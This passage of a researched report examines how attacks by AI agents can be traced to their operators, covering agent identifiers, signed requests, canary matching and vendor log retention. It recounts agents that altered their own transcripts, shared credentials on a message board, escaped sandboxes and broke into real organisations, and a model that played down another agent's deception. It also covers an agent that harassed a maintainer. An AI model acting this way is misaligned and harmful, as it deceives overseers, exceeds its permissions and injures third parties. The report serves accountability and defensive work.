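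All the altered entries METR found were small, obvious tests, though it concedes that it might have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the two are referring to different logs. If METR is right, investigators could identify the correct run but be wrong about what it did because its transcript had been altered.

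Other records were incomplete or uncertain:

- When a container reset, the transcript could lose its most recent activity.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the systems hosting it. METR thinks tampering unlikely but cannot rule it out.
- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. A CGNAT lookup would be useless with times that rough, but here the content of the messages did most of the work.

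The amount of evidence was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices, so it relied on AI agents to do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it played down how deceptive that agent had been.

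METR could not inspect OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI chose what data to provide and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigation was still much more independent than a company's account of itself.

### Break-ins that only the operator noticed

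OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs that might have had internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been taking part in hacking exercises that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet.

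The earliest incident dated from April, so at least twelve weeks had passed before anyone connected it to Anthropic. The company notified the three organisations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the break-in.

Attribution usually starts with the victim and looks for the attacker, but Anthropic started with a transcript that showed which run had acted, and had to find the victim. It therefore already knew the operator and the run, which are hard to establish from outside. It also didn't have to separate cooperating agents, because each run involved a single instance of Claude working alone. Four runs attacked the same company, but each had its own transcript.

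In one of these attacks, Claude Mythos 5 used a free email provider to open an account on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automated defences removed the package, but an investigator looking into the account would have found a free email address, with no obvious way to trace it to Anthropic.

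Even Anthropic's own first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unrecognised for at least six months. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while collecting transcripts for METR to review. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

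Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, from July, which had accepted Claude's repeated statements that it thought it was in a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. So even with the operator and run known, complete transcripts were not enough to establish why the model had acted.

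The organisation testing an AI agent is sometimes neither its vendor nor the victim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

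### An operator who stayed anonymous

In all these cases a company or public body was running the agents and eventually said so. No such institution was running the agent that targeted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, offered the project a code change. Shambaugh turned it down because the project wanted a human behind each contribution, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

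He could see the agent's public accounts and everything it had posted, but not who was running it. The name was the agent's, and identifying its operator would have required records from the services it used.

Later that month the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied telling it to write the post. The operator also said the agent had switched between models from several vendors so that no one company could see everything it was doing.

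That arrangement would make it harder to match a victim's evidence to a vendor's logs. Even if one vendor had found the model call that produced the post, it might not have held the earlier calls that explained it. The confession did not reliably explain the post either, because nobody outside could check whether the operator had really given no such order. Shambaugh learned something about how the agent worked, but he still could not name its operator.

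### How cases get into the record

| Case | Who noticed the attack first? | What revealed the source? | How long did that take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | Matching credentials, hostname and account | Nine days from the first theft of server data |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents, April 2026 | Anthropic | Its own transcripts | At least 12 weeks |
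| Anthropic, fourth incident, January 2026 | Anthropic | Its own transcripts | At least six months |
| Shambaugh, February 2026 | The victim | An anonymous confession | Less than a month, but without a name |

No victim in these cases identified the operator from its own evidence. Hugging Face came closest, since it had the hostname and the Organization 1 account, but OpenAI's request brought the two investigations together. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly describes OpenAI as supplying the part of the story that Hugging Face could not.

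This record doesn't show how often attacks are traced to their source. If victims never traced an attack themselves and companies published every attack they found in their own files, every published case would have a known source, however many others remained unsolved. An attack would not appear at all if the victim never noticed it and the agent's operator never looked. That would have happened with the two victims Anthropic reached in July if the company had not gone through its transcripts.

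METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list mainly shows how agents misbehave, and can't be used to estimate how often victims fail to find an agent's operator, because it only includes agents whose developers are already known.

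The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are also unusual because the vendor was the operator. OpenAI could search its model transcripts, internal network and list of evaluations without asking permission. The retailer and its vendor would each hold only part of the equivalent evidence, and neither would have much reason to look for victims. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training. A vendor that did the same with its customers' transcripts would read a great deal of private material to find a handful of attacks.

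## Could each agent carry an identifier of its own?

For a week, Hugging Face had logs full of stolen tokens and didn't know whose agents had used them. If the agents had sent an identifier with each request, it could have led to OpenAI, and a specific enough one could also have distinguished hundreds of runs from one another. Some companies already use such identifiers internally, but the ones that reach outside websites are much less specific and usually identify a platform that many customers share.

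### What each proposal would identify

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own ID. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction, so it corresponds closely to an agent run. All instances of a system share one part of the ID, and the other part is unique to each instance. The ID can also hold or link to information such as the system's safety documentation, earlier incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

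With such IDs, the supplier in the forty-run example could block run 17 and report it to whoever issued the ID. The issuer could then stop that run and leave the other thirty-nine running.

The links between IDs help when one agent creates others. Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent starts sub-agents at several vendors to make phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But a user can break a link by copying one instance's inputs into a new one by hand. Vendors would also miss a system that a user had assembled at home from instances the vendors host.

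*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from identity binding, which links the agent or its actions to a legally accountable person or company. The paper compares identity binding to the way number plates and registries link cars to drivers. Anyone can read a plate, but the driver's name is in the registry. Similarly, an agent could show its ID to everyone while only certain authorities could look up its user.

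South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, begin with the user. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the service where the user logged in.
- The agent's ID token describes the agent and can include a unique identifier.
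- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

A service that receives the delegation token can check that this user authorised this agent. It can also identify the run if the user issues a separate token for each one. If an employee of the retailer signs one token for all forty runs, the supplier learns who authorised the lookups but not which run made them.

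Cloud engineers already have a way to tell running programs apart. Under a set of standards called SPIFFE, an issuer checks a running process and gives it a short-lived certificate. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) considers this the most mature option for authenticating agents, and it can distinguish thousands of copies of the same agent running at once. Such certificates could have distinguished OpenAI's runs from one another in the logs of the service the runs were misusing. However, a certificate does not identify the person who started the process, and an outside company must trust the issuer to rely on the certificate.

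Payment companies have come closest to recording the human's instruction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). This works better for a purchase than for a loose instruction such as "keep prices up to date", which doesn't authorise any particular lookup.

### One signed request, field by field

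Websites already receive some agent identifiers through Web Bot Auth, an IETF project that lets agents sign their web requests. The sender computes a signature from parts of the request and a private key. The website can check the signature with a public key that the sender publishes, but cannot use that key to forge a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

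Willison published the headers of a request sent on 4 August 2025 by ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web for its users. The format has changed slightly since then, but the main fields are the same.

| Field | Value | What it tells the website |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Where to find the sender's public keys |
| keyid | A fingerprint beginning "otMqcjr1" | Which of those keys to use |
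| Covered parts | Site, method, path and Signature-Agent | The signature is valid only for this type of request to this page |
| created, expires | 20:53:58 and 21:53:58 UTC | The signature is valid for one hour |
| nonce | A long random string | Whether someone has copied the request, if the site remembers the string |
| tag, alg | web-bot-auth, ed25519 | The purpose of the signature and the algorithm |

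These fields identify ChatGPT, but not the customer, the customer's employer or the session. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes another request, signed three days earlier, with the same key and the same Signature-Agent, so neither field distinguishes one session from another. Meunier and Major explain that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

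The website faces the same problem as with CGNAT. It has good evidence of which shared identity sent the request, but anyone using ChatGPT agent at 20:53:58 could be responsible. If the website blocks chatgpt.com, it blocks all of those users.

The nonce could serve the same purpose as a source port. It is almost certainly unique to the request, so if the website logged it and OpenAI recorded which session used it, OpenAI could find the session. The creation time comes from the sender's clock, so a wrong clock at the website would matter less than it does in a CGNAT lookup. But the draft doesn't require a nonce, and neither party has to keep a record of one. A website with an ordinary server log probably wouldn't record the nonce, just as it doesn't record the port.

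The protocol lets a request carry two signatures. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent signs first and the remote browser it uses signs second. If the retailer and its browser provider did the same, the signatures would identify the operator as well as the platform. An agent can also sign extra headers, so the retailer's gateway could add a signed run number. Each run could also have its own key, but the supplier would then have to fetch a new public key for every run, even one that lasted ten minutes.

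| Identifier | Platform | Operator | User | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | Yes | From the issuer's records | From the issuer's records | Yes |
| Delegation token | If the agent's token includes it | If the user's token includes it | Yes | Only if each run has its own token |
| Workload certificate | Not necessarily | Often, through the issuer | No | Yes, if each run is a separate process |
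| ChatGPT agent's signature | Yes | No | No | No |

### Who signs, and who sets the standard

Most of the early signers sell a service to many customers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first group as ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and notes that the companies' end customers, not necessarily the companies themselves, use the remote browsers. Cloudflare's own remote browser also signs its requests, and Cloudflare classes access through it as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does.

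AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began offering signed requests for its customers' agents in October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) lists Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security among the companies that check the signatures. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, AWS signed the requests with a key belonging to the service. Raman wrote in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* that AWS intended to issue customer-specific keys as the protocol was finalised, which would let websites tell operators apart. AWS already gives every agent a distinct identifier inside its own systems, but outside websites don't receive it.

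The working group had planned to submit the standard's specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but Meunier and Major's document was still a working draft on 1 September. The draft leaves delegation to a separate, unfinished specification, so a website that receives two signatures cannot conclude that one signer authorised the other.

Work at NIST, the US standards agency, was at an even earlier stage in spring 2026. Otsuka and colleagues report that its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no guidance on implementing them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. None of the standards that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement, and the largest gap was in chains where one agent delegates to another.

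Many companies do not give their agents separate identities, even internally. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, as the retailer does.

### An identifier can be unique without being permanent

The main objection to agent identifiers is that they would let companies and governments track the people who use agents. Chan and colleagues raise it against their own 2024 proposal. Websites could track an agent's ID wherever it appeared, much as they do with cookies, and a personal assistant that ran for months would reveal a great deal about its user. Someone could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, or a government could demand it. Companies might also rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse service to some of them.

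Much of this objection applies to long-lived identifiers, which tracing does not need. The retailer could give run 17 a random identifier, use it with one supplier for ten minutes and never use it again. The supplier could not connect it to the next run, but the retailer could still look it up. An identifier for a single run can therefore reveal less to outsiders than a permanent name for the agent. Meunier and Major likewise advise against keys tied to a particular person and long-lived, globally unique key identifiers.

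If an identifier lasts for only one run, a supplier who blocks run 17 today won't recognise the same agent tomorrow. Blocking and reputation require a permanent identifier, but this could be the operator's name, which is usually less private than a person's.

South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as another way to reveal less. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about its holder, and an agent can use one to disclose only the facts that a service needs, such as the user's permission to make a purchase. The service can check the credential without always contacting a central identity provider, which could otherwise log where the agent went.

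Neither method hides what the agent does. If an agent books one household's medical appointments, the bookings identify the household. The operator's register of runs also remains sensitive. In the EU, the court's limits on retaining identity data could restrict a law requiring operators to keep such a register.

### China divides the record between two agencies

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that ties agents to verified people without revealing those people's identities to the services the agents use. Its authors come from organisations that built or operate the system, which they planned to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The paper reports no results from actual use.

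In a method called split-knowledge binding, a person first proves their identity, partly through a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center (SIC), a separate government body. The person then registers a public key for each agent with SIC, which issues a credential for that agent. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it belongs to some verified person, and the service keeps the proof.

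| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The service that the agent called | The agent's identifier and a proof for each call | The reference number and the name |
| SIC | The agent's identifier, its public key and the reference number | The name |
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the name | Any record of the agent |

If the agent defrauds someone, a legal authority takes the agent's identifier from the service's records, compels SIC to hand over the matching reference number, and then compels the ministry to hand over the name that goes with that number. The reference number links two sets of records, as the private address does in a CGNAT lookup. In CGNAT the internet provider holds both sets, but here SIC and the ministry hold one each, and only the legal authority sees the matching entries from both.

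This protects people well against companies, and against a thief or a dishonest employee at one agency, but not against the state, because both agencies belong to it and no technical control blocks an improper request. The system does not notify the person traced, and neither agency's log shows the whole trace. He and colleagues admit all of this. They argue that such a system is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority, but they decline to judge whether Chinese courts do, which is the most important question about their system.

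A lawful trace may also lead to the wrong person. A straw principal is a real person whose verified identity someone else obtains through payment, coercion or theft and uses to run agents. He et al. write that every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Under their design, a person who passes the identity check once can register any number of agents, so an organiser who paid one person could run a thousand agents under that name. The police would reach the registered person but would still have to find the organiser by other means, as they do when a subscriber turns out not to be the user.

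Victims cannot look up a name and must persuade an authority to start a trace. The trace may also fail to identify a single agent. Sub-agents that connect to the system through their parent share the parent's key, so their proofs look identical. If the forty runs were sub-agents of one parent, the system would lead to a responsible human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identification, but it could not pick out run 17.

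### Limiting abuse without identifying anyone

Anonymous credentials, by contrast, let a service limit what each user can do without learning who the user is or being able to find out later.

One way to build them is with blind signatures. An issuer checks a customer's identity and agrees to sign, say, 100 tokens a day without seeing them. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third number, d, secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising any suitable value to the power e and then to the power d, and taking the remainder after division by n, gives back the original value. To get a signature on a token t, the customer picks a random number r and sends t × r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns

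(t × r^e)^d = t^d × r (mod n).

The customer divides by r and gets t^d, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. A service can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives t, and can refuse any token already spent. Because r was random, the issuer cannot match a spent token to the customer who requested it.

If the retailer's agents had each been given 100 tokens a day for the supplier, run 17 would have stopped after 100 lookups instead of making thousands an hour, and nobody would have needed to identify it. But the limit wouldn't prevent harm that takes only one request, such as uploading a malicious package. If the issuer has 10,000 customers with unspent tokens, any of them could have sent that request, which is far more candidates than the 16 subscribers behind a Belgian address. Customers can also give their tokens to someone else.

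Some anonymous credentials allow tracing if enough independent parties cooperate. With a threshold of three out of five, for example, two corrupt parties could not reveal a name. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design, because the barrier is mathematical, but they object that it would be difficult to run nationally and that the state would probably appoint the parties anyway. Web Bot Auth does not cover anonymous credentials.

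### Stolen keys and agents that never sign

If someone steals an agent's key, the requests they send will carry the owner's identity. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that this could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. The British police cases support that advice, since officers acted on records that looked precise but were wrong.

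If a key is stolen, Web Bot Auth gives its owner no quick way to cancel it. The owner can stop publishing the key, but websites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which takes up to 24 hours in the draft's example. At 5,000 requests an hour, a thief could send 120,000 requests in the owner's name in those 24 hours.

An attacker may not need the key. If a signature covers only the name of the site, anyone who sees one request can reuse its signature for any page there until the signature expires. ChatGPT agent's signature also covers the method and path, so a copied signature would work only for the same type of request to the same page.

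Short-lived certificates give a thief less time to use a stolen one. They do less to stop agents from sharing credentials deliberately, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, because an agent can pass on each new credential as soon as it gets it.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying the key to both a person and a program. The operator authenticates with biometrics, and a cryptographic proof establishes which program ran. A thief who had only the key would fail both checks. But an operator willing to lend the key could presumably pass the biometric check for someone else. Forty copies of one program would also share one program identity.

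Vendors can attach identifiers to agents they run, but not to a model on somebody's own computer. In the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Users can modify and run these models without the developer's oversight. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic identifier service for these users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates. It would keep honest users from being locked out, but would do little about dishonest ones. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and publish keys at another.

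Enrolled operators can lose control of their agents too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox that belonged to another company's customer. Even if OpenAI had signed every request at its own gateway, requests from that sandbox would have arrived unsigned.

### Should a service refuse agents without identifiers?

A service could pressure operators to enrol by refusing every agent that does not identify itself, but Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend against going that far. They would focus on services where agents can do the most harm, such as those that handle large payments or contact people. These services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send, but should still let it in.

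Meunier and Major argue that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. This is roughly right while few agents sign, but would become less true as more did. Suppose 1% of agent requests are abusive and abusive agents never sign. A website that refuses unsigned requests would turn away about 79 honest requests for every abusive one if 20% of honest requests are signed, but only about five if 95% are.

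Five might be acceptable for a bank but not for a public library. The estimate is also optimistic, because abusers would have more reason to sign once websites began refusing unsigned requests. A signature from a shared platform would then get them in along with everyone else. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* programme therefore requires good behaviour as well as honest identification. It also accepts older forms of identification, including a published list of IP addresses combined with a stable browser description.

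### The precedent of IPv6

IPv6 offered internet providers a similar way to stop sharing addresses. The IETF first specified it in 1995, but 22 years later Belgium, the country furthest along, was only about halfway through adopting it. An IPv6-only device cannot communicate directly with an IPv4-only server, so early adopters had to keep supporting both. Other providers used CGNAT to put off the change.

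Signed requests should spread more easily, because a website that ignores the signature can still answer the request. The signer also benefits immediately, since AWS promises its customers fewer CAPTCHAs. But a platform-level signature is enough for that. An identifier for each run mainly helps victims and investigators, while the operator has to maintain it and may be creating evidence against itself. Unless services or regulators ask for more, signatures could easily end up identifying only the platform and not the individual run.

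Belgium limited how many users could share an IP address, which made CGNAT less worthwhile for its largest providers. A similar limit on how many operators may share a signing key could further increase adoption of separate keys by making them the cheaper choice for agent platforms.

Even full adoption would not eliminate record-keeping. A device's IPv6 address changes so often that investigators still need a record of who had it at a particular time. Random run identifiers would require the same kind of record, which the operator would usually keep.

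## Can a victim's evidence be matched to a model vendor's logs?

If an operator gives its agents no identifiers, or won't say which run an identifier belonged to, the best remaining record is often the vendor's log of model calls. That log shares no field with the victim's log, so Chocron and colleagues propose creating one. Someone puts a distinctive signal into content the agent will read, then asks vendors which of their sessions received it.

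Matching works very well when the victim's evidence is an exact string that reaches the vendor intact. When the evidence is a combination of ordinary features, the search usually returns a list of mostly innocent accounts. In both cases the vendor must still have the logs, and many vendors keep them for only 30 days or not at all.

### Planting the signal

Chocron and colleagues call the signal a canary. An authority plants it on the victim's behalf. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider, as long as vendors can authenticate and audit its requests. Suppose one is helping the supplier that run 17 is flooding with price lookups:

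1. The authority picks a random reference code, and the supplier includes it in its next answer to the agent.
2. The supplier records when the agent fetched that answer. The authority adds a margin on either side to allow for queues and inaccurate clocks.
3. The authority sends the code and the time window to every participating vendor, because it doesn't know which one hosts the model.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks the matches. It can then warn or restrict the account itself, or pass the result to the authority for legal process.

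The retailer doesn't have to register or cooperate, and the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions. The amount of work the search takes depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the whole log.

Run 17 is easy to reach because it keeps returning to the same API. If an agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next. For example, an agent contacting a company's employees in order will probably contact the next person on the list. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the authority learns nothing.

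### Exact strings and ordinary properties

The six random letters and digits in a code such as RMA-7T4Q19 allow about 2.2 billion (36^6) combinations. If 10,000 innocent sessions each contained one random code of the same form, the chance of any accidental match would be about 1 in 220,000. In tests with operators who were not hiding, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had put into a conversation or a server's response.

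Ordinary processing can still destroy a code before it reaches the vendor. The retailer's software might extract the price and discard the rest of the answer. A voice agent might mishear the code, and a long-running agent might replace its earlier messages with a summary that omits the code. The code is safer in text that the agent needs, such as a filename or a product name.

When exact wording may not survive, the authority can use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Any single property will appear in many innocent sessions, so the authority secretly draws k properties from a longer list. The vendor runs a classifier over each session and counts a match if it detects at least m of the k.

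If each property appeared independently in a share p of innocent sessions, the chance that one of those sessions matched by accident would be

Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed from j = m to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j properties out of k. With p at 10%, an accidental match on at least three of five has a probability of about 0.9%, and on at least four of five about 0.05%. Real properties tend to occur together, so the rate has to come from measurement.

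### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tested combinations of properties in conversations, web pages and cyberattacks. They generated 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve messages each and rewrote some of the human text to carry the signal. They also marked pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, and had an agent attempt fifteen purpose-built hacking exercises on marked pages.

The last column applies each false positive rate to 10,000 innocent sessions.

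| Setting | Unmarked sample | Rule | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | Innocent matches in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 180,000 chats | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Web | About 200,000 pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Cyber | 150 attempts | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Conversation, stricter | 180,000 chats | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web, stricter | About 200,000 pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |

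The conversation figures are the most reliable, because in the other two settings the marked material was longer than the unmarked, which gave the classifier more input. Chocron and colleagues did not run a comparison at equal length, and they acknowledge that the extra length may have raised the share of marked sessions found.

The cyber sample is also very small. One false match in 150 changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points, and the 96.4% appears to come from 27 successes in 28 marked attempts. The researchers chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing how several settings performed.

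None of the tests used a vendor's real logs. In the web test, each page counted as a session, but a real agent may read dozens of pages in one session and pick up more ordinary properties. The false positive rate could therefore be higher in practice.

An operator who tries to evade the search can lower the share of sessions found, slightly in some settings and much more in others. But evasion tends to damage the agent's own work or make it turn away ordinary traffic.

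### One true match among 150 false ones

A false positive rate of 1.5% sounds low until a vendor applies it to everyone. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window and one belonged to the culprit, the conversation search would return about 150 innocent sessions, and probably the right one. With N sessions, a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the chance that a randomly chosen match is the right one is approximately

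t / (t + (N − 1) × f),

which here is about 0.6%. The stricter rule raises it to about 3.8%, with 20 innocent matches, but it misses the culprit in about one case in five, and then every match is innocent.

The search has still narrowed the candidate set from 10,000 sessions to about 151, about three times the 50 subscribers French police investigated. That figure is optimistic, because Chocron and colleagues have in mind vendors with millions of concurrent sessions. With one million sessions, the two conversation rules would return about 15,000 and 2,000 innocent sessions respectively.

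A wider time window makes the list of candidate sessions longer. If 10,000 sessions are active at any moment and each lasts ten minutes, a ten-minute window includes about 20,000 sessions. Asking five vendors of the same size instead of one multiplies the number of false matches by five. If the culprit's vendor declines to take part, the others will still return their usual number of matches, and all of them will be false.

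Planting a second signal with a fresh set of properties would help. If the two searches were independent, the second would cut the 150 innocent matches to about two. A third would usually leave none, and the culprit would pass all three about 90% of the time. But the searches wouldn't be fully independent, because some sessions contain a lot of ordinary properties. The conversation results hint at this. If properties occurred independently, a 1.5% match rate for three of five properties would mean that each appears in about 12% of sessions, which predicts a 0.02% match rate for six of nine. The measured rate was ten times higher, although the classifiers may not have been equally sensitive in both tests.

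### Before suspending or naming anyone

Chocron and colleagues want vendors to review matches before acting on them, and to set stricter thresholds where a mistake would do more harm. The best corroboration is probably the model's outputs in the same log. If a session belongs to run 17, its outputs should include requests for lookups from this supplier just before those lookups appear in the supplier's records. Few of the 150 innocent sessions would contain such a request.

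Exact string matches need this check too, because they show only what the agent read in a session, not what it did. If the authority put its code on a public page, an innocent person's research assistant may also have read it.

A vendor could reasonably slow down a session whose inputs and outputs both match the victim's evidence. Suspending the account is more serious, because it would stop the retailer's other thirty-nine runs and the account holder may also be a victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse of its models involved stolen enterprise credentials. Before suspending an account, the vendor should check for signs of theft, such as a sudden change in where the key is used. Blaming a particular person would require evidence from outside the vendor's log, such as the operator's records of who started the run.

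### A warrant based on ChatGPT's answers

Investigators have matched outside evidence to a vendor's log without planting anything. An undercover US agent was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The government then obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account that produced those exchanges, and OpenAI apparently complied. This was the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for user data, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025).

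Pfefferkorn, a specialist in surveillance law, considers a false match highly unlikely in that case because the responses were long and specific. By contrast, a warrant for everyone who searched for a particular street address might identify an arsonist along with party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Searching for a combination of ordinary properties carries a similar risk of including uninvolved people. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), Pfefferkorn argues that US law requires a warrant for prompts and responses, and urges AI companies to resist overbroad requests.

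OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests would rule out many of them. A request must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a list of 151 candidates doesn't do, though a unique string might. Private litigants cannot use the procedure, so the supplier would need the police or another public body to act for it. OpenAI normally notifies a user before disclosing their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. Chocron and colleagues assume instead that the vendor keeps the request secret from the operator.

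### Why a watermark doesn't lead to an account

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a vendor adds to a model's output. In the most common kind, software divides the vocabulary into green and red lists before each word and makes green words slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text without a watermark should contain about 100 green words, give or take seven. A text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. But the vendor adds the same pattern for every customer, so the watermark doesn't reveal which account produced the text.

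Model fingerprints have the same limitation, because thousands of accounts may be using the identified model. A fingerprint identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions or from a signal its developer trained into it. It could still suggest which vendor to ask first, unless several companies host the same open model.

A vendor could in principle give each account its own watermark, but it would have to test a text against all of them. With ten million accounts and one false match per million tests, about ten innocent accounts would match. The supplier can also see almost nothing that Run 17 writes, apart from short price requests.

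If an agent sends someone a threatening email, the vendor can search its stored outputs for the email's wording, provided nobody rewrote it on the way. The ChatGPT warrant relied partly on text the model had written, so Chocron and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that any signal leading to an account must be one the authority sends into the agent.

### How long vendors keep the logs

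Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor still has the text of each call. In November 2026, whether it did depended on the vendor, the model and the customer's contract, according to OpenAI's and Google's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The Gemini API row comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*, as of February.

| Service | What the vendor keeps by default | How long | Main exception |
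|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can exclude their content |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days | Zero retention for some customers |
| Anthropic API, other models | No prompts or outputs | Not applicable | Up to 2 years if flagged as misuse |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | None stated |
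| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, if a classifier flags them | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Google Cloud, advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Approved projects |

Anthropic's pages differ on data retention for its ordinary models. One of them, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, stated in June that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, which suggests that it stores them for a while. Longer retention for flagged content wouldn't help the supplier much, because a request to look up a price is unlikely to trigger a misuse classifier.

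Keeping logs for 30 days would have been long enough in the Hugging Face case, where it took nine days to identify the source, but not for the earliest break-in that Anthropic disclosed in July, which the company took at least twelve weeks to find. If a government agency makes a valid request, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then another 90, but the request must arrive before the data is deleted.

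If a customer has a zero-retention agreement, the vendor may have nothing to search. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, but those results don't contain the text that the agent read. A vendor could perhaps scan incoming requests for the authority's signal instead, if the authority announced the signal before planting it.

### When the customer holds the log

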